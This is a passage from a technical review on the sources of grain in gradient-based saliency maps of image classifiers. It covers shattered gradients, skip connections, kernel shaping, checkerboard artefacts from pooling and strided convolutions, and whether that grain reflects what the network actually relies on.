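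Veit and colleagues supported their account with two tests. They deleted single branches from the trained network, and accuracy barely changed except at the downsampling branches, whereas deleting any layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. They also trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen branches for each batch, so that it never used long routes. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for the full network, which is not a significant difference. *On residual network depth*, a 2025 paper on the same view of ResNets, cites a related finding that a wide and much shallower ResNet can outperform a very deep and thin one. It also describes later attempts to formalise that view.

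### Shrinking the branch without batch normalization

If deep networks are trainable because their branches are small, they should train without batch normalization as long as something else shrinks the branches. To test this, De and Smith first confirmed that the variance in a random convolutional ResNet grows in proportion to depth, which the argument depends on. They then removed batch normalization, put a learnable multiplier on each branch, and trained networks of three depths on CIFAR-10. In the table, d is the number of branches, and the figures are test accuracies in per cent.

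| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| No multiplier, output of each block divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

The third row is the most informative. Dividing by √2 keeps the signal and the gradient at a steady size, yet the 100-layer network trained poorly and the 1,000-layer network did not train at all, so a steady size is not enough for training. Theorem 2 predicts that the correlation still decays exponentially in this case. But De and Smith did not measure correlations, and without normalization the signals from different inputs become nearly identical with depth, which could also prevent learning.

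A multiplier of 1/√d has a counterpart in highway networks, which came slightly before ResNets. A highway layer mixes its input with a new signal, and a learned gate sets the proportions. Balduzzi and colleagues replaced the gates with two fixed numbers,

xₗ = γ₁·xₗ₋₁ + γ₂·W·ReLU(xₗ₋₁), with γ₁² + γ₂² = 1.

Here φ is γ₂², so the gradient correlation is (1 − γ₂²/2)ᴸ. If γ₂² = 1/L, this is (1 − 1/(2L))ᴸ, which tends to 1/√e, or about 0.61, as the network gets deeper, so adding layers to an already deep network barely changes the correlation. But each layer does less as the depth grows. In a 100-layer network of this kind, each branch supplies 1 per cent of the variance in its layer's output, so every layer starts out very close to the identity.

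### The "looks linear" initialization

To test directly whether shattering makes deep networks hard to train, Balduzzi and colleagues also designed a ReLU network without skip connections whose gradients do not shatter at initialization. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so they chose starting weights that make the ReLU network behave like a linear one.

The method uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Each unit outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer starts with mirrored weights, W for the first output and −W for the second. If W is 2, an input of 0.3 gives 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0 = 0.6, and an input of −0.3 gives 2 × 0 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.6. The slope is 2 in both cases, even though a different ReLU is active in each. Training soon breaks the symmetry. If an update changes the weights to 2.1 and −1.9, the slope becomes 2.1 for positive inputs and 1.9 for negative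 ones, so the network is no longer linear.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" (Balduzzi et al., 2017) compares networks that have paired outputs and mirrored weights with ordinary ReLU networks, networks that have paired outputs but ordinary random weights, and ResNets. All were narrow convolutional networks of up to 198 layers trained on CIFAR-10, and each result is the average of ten runs. The two kinds with ordinary weights and no skip connections got steadily worse with depth. At 198 layers, the ordinary ReLU network was less accurate than a linear classifier, which reached 40 per cent. The networks with mirrored weights performed about as well as the ResNets.

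The paired outputs can't explain this, since one of the failing networks also had them. But the mirrored weights were also orthogonal, while the other networks started with independent random weights. De and Smith note that even deep linear networks, whose gradients cannot shatter, are hard to train with independent Gaussian weights. The experiment therefore changed two things that help very deep networks, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the shattering. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried another way to make the network linear at the start, using a ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is learned and begins at 1. It seemed to work less well in preliminary tests, for reasons they could not identify.

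### Kernel shaping

Later methods make deep networks trainable without skip connections by adjusting the activation function. They start from a curve C(c) that gives the cosine similarity of a wide random network's outputs for two inputs with similarity c. In a deep ReLU network this curve is almost flat, because the outputs are nearly identical whatever the inputs. Martens and colleagues argue that such a network learns slowly or generalizes poorly.

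For inputs with many dimensions, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is approximately the slope of the curve at c divided by its slope at c = 1. If the curve is flat except near c = 1, the gradients are therefore unrelated for all but very similar inputs. Keeping the curve close to a straight line prevents this shattering, even though the methods for doing so were designed with the signals in mind.

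However, Martens and colleagues disagree with Balduzzi and colleagues about the consequences. They predict that a wide enough network with unrelated gradients would still fit its training data, mainly by changing its early layers, but would be unlikely to generalize to new data.

Deep Kernel Shaping replaces an activation function φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and calculates the four constants from the network's structure. (This β is a shift, unrelated to branch scaling.) With this method, networks without skip connections or normalization trained on ImageNet about as fast as ResNets, but only with more elaborate optimizers such as K-FAC, which adapts each step to an estimate of the loss's curvature. These networks were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets on new images.

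Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap with a version for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope α instead of blocking them. Each layer then multiplies the gradient correlation by

1 − ((1 − α)²/(1 + α²))·θ/π,

where θ is the angle between the two signals. With α = 0 this is the factor for ordinary ReLUs, and with α = 1 the layer is linear and loses nothing. Their method picks α to suit the depth. One of their examples requires perpendicular inputs to leave the network with a similarity of 0.5. For 50 layers, that works out to a slope of about 0.72 and a gradient correlation of about 0.34, compared with 0.0009 for ordinary ReLUs without normalization. As with highway networks, the correlation survives because every layer is close to linear. Zhang and colleagues report that a 50-layer network of this type came close to the accuracy of the matching ResNet on ImageNet, and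 that accuracy did not fall as they added layers.

Martens and colleagues also tested the "looks linear" initialization on ImageNet. With K-FAC, training broke down at every setting they tried, perhaps because large steps destroyed the mirror symmetry too quickly. With SGD and a limit on the size of each update, the initialization did about as well as kernel shaping.

Experiments on networks with kernel shaping suggest that skip connections do more than improve a network at initialization. With K-FAC, adding skip connections to these networks made little difference to training speed, except with ordinary ReLUs. With SGD, adding them helped a great deal, even though the networks' gradients are not shattered at initialization. Shattering at initialization therefore can't be the only reason networks without skip connections are hard to train with SGD.

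### Do skip connections make trained saliency maps smoother?

In the 2025 experiment that also tested batch normalization, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that skip connections slightly increased the share of high frequencies in the input gradient. If the graininess of saliency maps were left over from shattering, one would expect skip connections to make the maps smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues note this tension with the theory of shattered gradients and leave it for further research.

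The shallowness of the networks, which had five layers in the main experiments and slightly more in this one, does not explain the result. For six layers, Theorem 1 gives a correlation of 0.02 without skip connections, and Theorem 3 gives 0.45 with them. If grain followed directly from shattering, even networks this shallow should have shown a clear difference. Depth also had little effect on the spectra, although it is the main cause of shattering in the theory.

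The two results are compatible because the theory concerns how similar the gradients at different inputs are, while the spectra measure how grainy a single gradient map is. In the random linear model described earlier, for example, the gradient is identical at every input, but its map is as grainy as possible.

The studies also differ in that the theorems describe networks with random weights, whereas the ablation used trained networks, whose weights may have lost most traces of their starting values. The ablation therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theory, but it is evidence against using the theory to explain grainy maps from trained networks.

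## How much of the visible grain comes from pooling, strides and the activation function?

Image classifiers reduce resolution in stages. A ResNet-50, for example, shrinks a 224 by 224 image to a 56 by 56 grid in its early layers and to a 7 by 7 grid in its last ones. In the backward pass, each of these steps spreads the gradient over a finer grid, and most spread it unevenly. The gradient then varies from one pixel or small block to the next, which looks like grain.

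### How downsampling prints a pattern on the gradient

Max pooling divides a grid into windows, usually 2 by 2, and outputs the largest value in each. If a window contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the output is 0.9. A tiny change in any of the other three values doesn't change the output, so the position with 0.9 receives the whole gradient and the other three receive zero. Average pooling outputs the mean, 0.4, and passes a quarter of the gradient to each position.

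Suppose that a perfectly smooth gradient arrives, with a value of 1 at every window. Average pooling passes back ¼ to every position. Max pooling passes back 1 to one position in each window and 0 to the other three. The average is still ¼, but three quarters of the map's power now comes from variation around that average, at a scale of one or two pixels.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the output has half the resolution, and different pixels meet different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 kernel that has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. The windows don't overlap, so each pixel meets exactly one weight. If the output is the sum over all windows, the gradient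 at a pixel is just that weight. The top left corner of the gradient looks like this, and the rest repeats it:

```
+1  +1  +1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
+1  +1  +1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
```

This doesn't depend on the image, because a convolution is linear and has the same gradient at every input. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights, so the gradient there would be uniform, at 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

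Equal weights would remove the pattern only when the kernel's width is a multiple of the stride, as it is in this example. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the common case of width 3 and stride 2, where neighbouring windows overlap by one pixel. The pixels along a row then alternate between belonging to one window and two. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so even with equal weights, pixels that belong to four windows receive four times as much gradient as those that belong to one.

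A 1 by 1 kernel with a stride of 2 is the extreme case. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers, which use only a quarter of the positions in their input, on a fixed grid. The other three quarters get no gradient from the layer. In these networks, these layers replace the plain skip connection wherever the resolution drops, so the unused positions can still receive gradient through the residual branch.

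A network could in principle learn kernels that leave no pattern. For a 3 by 3 kernel with a stride of 2 and a smooth incoming gradient, the weights that reach each input position must add up to the same total. The blurring kernel with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1) meets this condition, with every total equal to 4. But *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that training rarely satisfies such a condition exactly, and proposes building a fixed smoothing layer into the network instead.

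These patterns attracted attention because they spoil images made by following the gradient. DeepDream, for instance, repeatedly changes a picture to increase the activation of chosen units. Odena and colleagues saw two kinds of artefact in its images, a regular checkerboard and a less organized fine pattern, and believed that max pooling caused the second. This fits the mechanisms above, since a strided convolution gives the same positions more weight in every image, while the positions that max pooling selects depend on the image.

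They also found the effect in generative adversarial networks, where an image generator learns from the input gradient of a second network, the discriminator. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported that every strided convolution or pooling layer creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient's magnitude. They considered this an important but incomplete explanation for the fine patterns in their own optimized images.

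### Measuring the pattern layer by layer

Muzellec and colleagues measured how much fine detail the gradient picks up on its way back through a network. At each layer of a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet, they fitted a line to the gradient's Fourier amplitudes, where a slope closer to zero means more fine detail. The slope jumped at each downsampling step and stayed about the same within the blocks between them. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which suggests that the jumps come from the architecture rather than from training.

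The jumps are weaker evidence than they appear. The gradient map changes size at every downsampling step, so the lines before and after the step cover different frequency ranges. Muzellec and colleagues themselves warn against comparing slopes between blocks for this reason.

Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids the problem. When Muzellec and colleagues built a ResNet50 with average pooling, the checkerboard faded and the gradient had less fine detail at every stage. However, this version replaced both the max pooling and the strided convolutions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some power also remained at the highest frequencies, which they suspected was due to striding. Average pooling with a stride does leave some fine detail, because the gradient is constant within each window and can jump at its edges.

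VGG16 allows a cleaner test because it downsamples only by max pooling. In the backward pass, the gradient's amplitude increased towards the high frequencies right after each max pooling layer, and the convolutions that followed smoothed the gradient again. When average pooling replaced max pooling, the gradient had less fine detail after the pooling layers than after the convolutions. Changing the stride of the max pooling from 2 to 1 also reduced the fine detail, while changing it from 2 to 4 made little difference. With a stride of 1 the windows overlap, so a position that isn't the maximum in one window can still receive gradient from another.

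The experiments on VGG16 are good evidence that max pooling adds grain, but they don't measure how much of the grain in the final saliency map comes from pooling. That map is the gradient at the input. Before reaching the input, the gradient passes back through the network's first convolutions, which remove some of the grain that pooling adds.

Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradients of three ImageNet classifiers and scored how well the resulting saliency maps picked out important pixels. The score rose by about 0.10 for ResNet50V2 and 0.07 for ConvNeXt, but only 0.01 for a vision transformer (ViT). They attributed the ViT's small gain to transformers' lack of max pooling and striding.

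A vision transformer (ViT) has one strided step. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16 by 16 kernel and a stride of 16. If those weights vary smoothly across the patch, the pattern they leave in the input gradient is smooth too, so a stride does not always produce fine grain.

ConvNeXt has no max pooling, yet its gradient was the grainiest of the twelve that Jiang and Chen measured, which is evidence against max pooling as the only cause. It reduces resolution with 2 by 2 kernels and a stride of 2, as in the worked example. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites Muzellec and colleagues in naming pooling as the likely reason that gradient-based explanations do poorly on convolutional networks, but their results fit better with downsampling in general as the cause.

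### Does max pooling make maps worse or better?

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, came to almost the opposite conclusion and recommended max pooling for interpretability. Grabska-Barwińska made a map for each hidden layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by multiplying the layer's activity by its gradient and summing over the channels, then removed pixels from the image, starting with the least important according to the map, until the network's classification changed.

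To find out how much of the effect came from the texture of the maps, Grabska-Barwińska repeated the test with maps that belonged to other images. Such a map has no information about the image being tested, but removing pixels in a fine-grained pattern confuses a network more than removing smooth patches. In VGG-16, about 10 per cent of the image signal could be removed with mismatched maps, whichever layer they came from. In ResNet-50, the amount depended strongly on the layer, with a local minimum just before each downsampling step except the first, the only one that uses max pooling. Grabska-Barwińska suspected that downsampling without pooling had left high-frequency artefacts in the maps.

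This is an indirect measure of grain, and the two networks also differ in their layer sizes, skip connections and batch normalization. Still, two details may explain why the results seem to conflict with those of Muzellec and colleagues.

The maps add up hundreds of channels, which partly averages out the scatter from max pooling because it selects different positions in different channels. With a smooth incoming gradient, the scatter after 2 by 2 max pooling is 1.7 times as large as the mean in a single channel, but only 0.11 times as large in the average of 256 channels whose selected positions are unrelated. A 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2 leaves the same positions empty in every channel, so adding up channels doesn't remove its grid. The estimate for 256 channels assumes that the gradients of most channels have the same sign. If the signs are mixed, the smooth part cancels as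 well, and max pooling has less of an advantage over the strided convolution.

The two studies also describe max pooling in ResNet differently. According to Grabska-Barwińska, ResNet-50 uses it only after the first layer, whereas Muzellec and colleagues describe it between the blocks of their ResNet. The version of ResNet50V2 in the Keras software library has max pooling layers there, but their windows are 1 by 1 with a stride of 2. The maximum of a single value is the value itself, so these layers only discard three positions out of four. If Muzellec and colleagues used this version, most of the max pooling in their ResNet was really striding, and both studies found the same fault in the same kind of network. The results for VGG16 would then be the only ones that show an effect of max pooling itself.

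### Removing the checkerboard from a trained network

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the pattern without changing what a trained classifier does. They replaced each strided convolution after the first with two ordinary 3 by 3 convolutions separated by bilinear downsampling, which computes each new value as a weighted average of neighbouring values. They trained only the new layers, to reproduce the output of the original ones.

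They also tested a simpler method that needs no training. It averages the gradient that a strided convolution passes back with three copies of it, shifted one pixel down, one pixel across, and one pixel in both directions. This changes the gradient without changing the network's predictions.

The table shows the grain of hidden-layer gradients in three networks trained on ImageNet. Grain is measured as the total variation of the gradient after dividing each channel by its average absolute value.

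| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with replacements | Total variation, replacements | Total variation, shifted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 73.12% | −11.1% | −18.7% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 76.05% | −8.2% | −13.2% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89% | 57.86% | −14.1% | −18.7% |

The replacements barely reduce accuracy, so a classifier can work without the uneven downsampling. The reductions in total variation are modest, but they may understate the effect on grain, because total variation also includes the differences at the edges of objects, which should remain in a good map.

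These figures are for hidden layers, not the pixel saliency maps that people usually look at. Herdt and colleagues left the first downsampling step unchanged because they only needed maps of deeper layers. In their ResNet34 examples, the original network's deeper maps had a strong checkerboard pattern, but the map at the input was smooth with or without the changes. The checkerboard therefore probably accounts for less of the grain at the input than in hidden layers.

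Herdt and colleagues then checked whether the cleaner maps still identified the parts of the image that the network relied on. The insertion score measures how quickly the network recognizes the class as pixels are restored to a blurred image, starting with the most important. The deletion score measures how long the network keeps recognizing the class as pixels are greyed out in the same order, so a lower score is better. They used DeepLift, a method that explains an output by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. Averaged over the ImageNet models and their hidden layers, the replacements raised the insertion score by 2.14 per cent, a slight improvement, but worsened the deletion score by raising it 11.8 per cent.

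Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make the original network rely on some positions more than others, while the network with replacements uses them more evenly. Deleting a few pixels would then harm the original network more. If so, the checkerboard accurately shows the derivatives, even though the positions it highlights are unrelated to the objects in the photograph.

A third version of the experiment supports this. Herdt and colleagues ran each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averaged the outputs, which makes the network use all positions equally. ResNet34's accuracy fell from 73.29 to 53.25 per cent, and ResNet50's from 76.15 to 73.00 per cent. Both networks are evidently sensitive to one-pixel shifts in the input of a strided layer, ResNet34 much more so.

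### How a sharp activation function could produce grain

A ReLU can put fine structure into a saliency map even in a network with a single layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) examined a small network that applies a random convolution and adds up the results. The network's saliency maps looked like the output of an edge detector, although it had learned nothing about edges. This is expected if ReLUs follow the convolution. When all the units around a pixel are on, the pixel's gradient is the sum of the kernel's weights, and when they are all off, it is zero. The gradient varies only where some of the units are on and others are off, which in a photograph tends to happen near edges.

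*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah et al., 2025) makes a more general argument, describing the gradient as a high-pass filter because taking a derivative amplifies rapid variation. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so a component with ten times the frequency comes out ten times as large. However, these frequencies describe how the output varies as pixel values change, and linking them to grain across the picture takes a further step.

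For that step, Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate a trained network by a weighted sum of its input's similarities to the training images. For very wide ReLU networks, theory suggests a similarity close to the Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp peak where x equals x′. Consider a row of four pixels with the values 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in the image being explained, and 0.5 throughout in a training image. If the kernel applies to each pixel separately, its derivatives along the row are

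0.82, 0.90, −0.90, −0.82.

The brightness increases gradually, but the derivative jumps from 0.90 to −0.90 where it passes the training image's value. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²), the derivatives would be

0.38, 0.20, −0.20, −0.38,

which change at a steady pace. Sudden jumps contain more high-frequency power than gradual changes, so a sharper function gives a grainier map. The argument requires images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in photographs.

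Applying the kernel to one pixel at a time is a questionable simplification. For whole images, the Laplace kernel is usually exp(−‖x − x′‖), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two images over all pixels. Its derivative with respect to one pixel is proportional to the difference between the images at that pixel. This difference passes through zero gradually, so the jump disappears unless the images are nearly identical everywhere. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason for sharp functions to have grainy gradients but doesn't establish it. Mehrpanah and colleagues stress that the kernel theory was not developed for explanations and needs experimental support.

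### Smoothing the ReLU

For the experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the SoftPlus function,

(1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)),

which turns the ReLU's corner into a curve. The larger β is, the sharper the curve, and in the limit the function becomes the ReLU. With β = 0.9, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from −2.4 to 2.4, so units switch on gradually and never block the gradient completely.

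They trained convolutional networks of three to five layers, without skip connections or batch normalization, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. The expected frequency of the gradient consistently rose with β over ten random starts per dataset. On Imagenette, a network with β = 0.9 had about half the expected frequency of one with ReLUs. The table gives this result and those for larger networks, with all values multiplied by 10,000.

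| Network | Training data | Activation function | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Imagenette | ReLU | 0.390 |
| Small convolutional network | Imagenette | SoftPlus, β = 0.9 | 0.202 |
| ViT-B/16 | Imagenette | ReLU | 0.239 |
| ViT-B/16 | Imagenette | GELU | 0.248 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | ReLU | 0.263 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | GELU | 0.222 |

The halving in the first two rows is the largest effect of a single design choice in these studies. The networks differed only in their activation function, but two features of the training complicate the comparison.

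On Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached only 60 per cent validation accuracy. ReLU networks usually learn faster, so they would have got there in fewer steps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that the gradient of a random model can look like white noise. A network trained for fewer steps may keep more of that initial noise, so training length could explain part of the difference.

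Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained networks for about 200 passes through the data without the accuracy limit. The sharper activation functions still gave more high-frequency power, though the trend was less clear, so a shorter training time probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the smoother networks now reached lower validation accuracy, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to restricting how much high-frequency information a network can learn. If they're right, some of the grain that smoothing removes comes from detail that helped the ReLU networks classify images.

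The spectra may also contain traces of downsampling. Some rise at the highest frequencies, which Mehrpanah and colleagues tentatively attribute to the networks' use of object edges. A checkerboard pattern that repeats every two pixels would cause a rise at the same frequencies. If the networks downsample with strides or max pooling, as most image classifiers do, the activation function cannot cause all of the remaining grain.

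### Depth and transformers

Depth had little effect on the spectra of Mehrpanah and colleagues' Imagenette networks at any learning rate they tried. The learning rate changed the shape of the spectra but not their general behaviour at high frequencies.

Kernel theory predicts this result, because in the limit of very wide networks, adding layers to a ReLU network does not make the peak of its kernel sharper or smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that the kernel picture is least intuitive about depth, and their networks were far shallower than the 50-layer ones in the work on shattering. The experiment shows that a ReLU network doesn't need to be deep to have a grainy gradient, but it doesn't show what happens at 50 layers.

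The transformers fit the smoothness argument less well. Most vision transformers (ViTs) use GELU, a smooth activation function that resembles a rounded ReLU. The theory predicts that switching to ReLU would make the gradient grainier, but of the two ViTs trained on Imagenette, the one with GELU had an expected frequency about 4 per cent higher. A difference this small could come from the random start of training. The activation function made much less difference in the ViTs than in the small convolutional networks, and both ViTs had far less grain than the convolutional network with ReLUs. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture produces a different kind of kernel, to which their theory may not apply.

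The ImageNet comparison (0.263 for ResNet-50 and 0.222 for ViT-B/16) can't isolate the effect of the activation function because the two networks differ in almost every respect. Jiang and Chen's measurements are more informative. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both use GELU, yet their gradients were about as grainy as those of a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, and much grainier than those of ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B reduce the resolution in several stages, as ResNet-50 does, while ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches once and then keeps the same resolution. This suggests that repeated downsampling matters more than a sharp activation function in large modern networks, although a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question.

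Even a ViT's gradient is not perfectly smooth. *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers' decisions, still averages its maps over slightly perturbed inputs to suppress high-frequency artefacts.

### Grain without shattering

Shattering reduces the correlation between gradients at different inputs, so any source of grain that leaves this correlation at 1 must be separate from shattering. Strided convolutions are one such source. A network made only of them is linear, so its gradient has the same checkerboard pattern for every image. Adding ReLUs may make the gradients at two inputs unrelated, but the strided layers are uneven in the same way for both. Weights that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, as in the random linear model, are another such source.

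Max pooling is different because it sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window. The gradient can therefore jump between nearly identical images when a different value becomes the largest. Max pooling also reduces the correlation between the gradients at unrelated images. With 2 by 2 windows, if the positions of the largest values in the two images are unrelated, a position that receives the gradient for one image has a one in four chance of receiving it for the other. By the path counting behind Theorem 1, each such layer would divide the correlation by four, whereas a ReLU layer divides it by two. The five max pooling layers of VGG16 alone would reduce it to about 0.001. The actual reduction may be much smaller, because real photographs share structure and trained weights are not random. However, the grain from max pooling does not depend on this reduction, since a single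 pooling layer already scatters the gradient within each map.

ReLUs also contribute to both effects, but the two effects depend differently on depth. In a random network with batch normalization, each added layer of ReLUs makes the gradients at different inputs less alike. In the small trained networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues, extra layers left the grain almost unchanged. A shallow ReLU network can therefore have a grainy saliency map even when its gradients at different images are still quite similar.

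## Does the noise show what the network uses?

A grainy saliency map could accurately show that a network responds to scattered pixels, or the grain could have little to do with how the network classifies images. Smilkov and colleagues considered both and leaned towards the second, that the grain is meaningless local fluctuation. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed instead that irrelevant features pass through a network's ReLUs and leave nonzero gradients in places that don't matter. Mehrpanah and colleagues hold that the grain reflects a real reliance on high-frequency information.

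These explanations are hard to tell apart because a gradient is, by definition, correct for infinitesimal changes. People disagree about whether it is also informative about larger changes, and whether a pixel's ability to change the score means that the network relied on it.

### Gradients on a patch that carries no information

Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after covering the top left corner of every training image with the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. Because the patch was identical in every image, it couldn't help the network tell the classes apart. It also made little difference to accuracy, which was 73.1 per cent with the patch and 74.6 per cent without. Yet the saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch, even in its inner 8 by 8 pixels, where the first layer's 3 by 3 kernels cover only the patch. They concluded that saliency maps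 can highlight uninformative features, but that this doesn't mean all the noise comes from irrelevant features.

The experiment shows that a pixel can have a nonzero gradient without carrying any information about the label. The gradient may still describe the network accurately, since the score might well change at the rate the gradient gives if someone altered the patch. The patch was the same in every training image, so training didn't teach the network to ignore changes in it.

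Shared convolution weights could produce this result on their own. A convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere, so it can't use edge detectors on the photograph without also applying them to the patch in the corner. In this network, only the fully connected layers at the end have separate weights for each position. Each position in the grid that feeds those layers responds to a 16 by 16 area of the image, which is larger than the patch. If the convolutions pad the image to preserve its size, 16 positions cover some of the patch, and 15 of those also cover part of the photograph. The network therefore couldn't discard all information from the patch without also discarding useful information from the photograph, unless the patch happened to switch the relevant units off.

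A fully connected network would be a useful comparison, because each pixel has its own weights. But the gradient on the patch might not disappear even there. If a pixel never changes, its weights only add a constant, and training doesn't push them towards zero unless it also penalizes large weights.

Kim and colleagues also compared objects with their backgrounds. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, ten per class, and blocked either background or object activations in the hidden layers, in random order. They tracked the correct class's lead over the next highest score, averaged over 50 random orders. Blocking object activations reduced the lead more. But when they inspected the feature maps by eye, they found that the network seemed to pass on background features about as readily as object features. They left measuring this to future work.

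A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if at least one active path connects it to the output, so noise in the background requires active units that are connected to background pixels. However, the object may have activated those units. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a + b), where a is an object pixel with value 0.9 and b is a background pixel with value 0. The unit's gradient is 1 with respect to both pixels, although b added nothing to its output.

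### How large is the change, and in what direction?

In an appendix to *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give a simple example of how a gradient can mislead. Adding a ripple ε·sin(mx) to a function changes its value by at most ε, but can change its slope by as much as mε. Take

f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(5,000x).

Apart from the ripple, the slope is 1. At x = 0, the exact slope is 6.

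| Change in x | Actual change in f | Predicted from slope 6 | Predicted from slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.004 | 0.0049 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The exact slope is better for the smallest change and much worse for the other two. If x were a pixel value, a change of 0.004 would be about one intensity step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, and the exact slope would be badly wrong even for that.

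Muzellec and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in trained ImageNet classifiers. They used the gradient to predict how the output would change when the image changed, then removed more and more of the gradient's high spatial frequencies and measured how much worse the predictions became. The filtered gradients predicted the change almost as well as the full one, and better than a gradient of zero, a gradient with its pixels shuffled, or random noise. The gradient therefore contained useful information, and most of it was evidently in the low spatial frequencies.

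This can be true only for changes to the image that are large enough for the full gradient to have errors. In a ReLU network, the full gradient is exact until a unit switches on or off or a different value becomes the largest in a max pooling window. A filtered gradient has errors even for the smallest changes, unless the change contains none of the frequencies that the filter removed.

The direction of the input change also matters. Brightening the whole image slightly adds no fine detail, so removing fine detail from the gradient can't affect the predicted change in output. If the change is a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, the prediction depends only on the gradient's fine detail.

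Random and adversarial changes to the input also affect the score very differently. Suppose an image has 150,528 input values and its gradient looks like random numbers from a normal distribution. If every input value changes by the same small amount and the gradient stays roughly constant, choosing each sign to lower the score changes it about 310 times as much as random signs typically do. A grainy gradient may therefore seem unimportant in a test with random noise even though an attacker could use it to lower the score substantially.

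In one test by Bhusal and colleagues, a gradient-based attack cut a standard network's accuracy on Imagenette from 96.3 to 1.6 per cent. To people, the altered images look like noisy versions of the originals, so the network must be responding to fine patterns that look like noise. This is good evidence that at least some of the network's sensitivity to such patterns is real. It doesn't show that any single saliency map is a good guide to that sensitivity, because these attacks recompute the gradient at every step.

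Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude differently from Muzellec and colleagues because they measure something else. They treat a smoothed gradient as the gradient of a smoother substitute network, and define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over the data. At each frequency ω, the gap weights the squared difference between the two functions by ω², so differences in rapid variation count most. In the example above, removing the ripple changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by up to 5. The ripple would therefore be negligible in a test based on outputs, but would count as most of the gradient in the explanation gap.

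The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so we can't use this measure to judge how well the plain gradient describes what the network uses. Their theorem linking grain to sharp changes in the function also doesn't show how much the network relies on those changes. According to the proof sketch, only their existence matters, not their number, so a few sharp changes that rarely affect a classification could be enough.

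Jiang and Chen's measurements suggest that the grain is more than local fluctuation. ConvNeXt-B's gradient was the grainiest they measured, yet it changed little when they added noise of one intensity step to the input. Much of the gradient must therefore describe a response that persists over changes of that size. The finest detail could still fluctuate, because their measure, cosine similarity, depends mainly on the frequencies with the most power.

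### Many weak clues

A network can also depend on scattered pixels that are each almost useless alone. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of the d others is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

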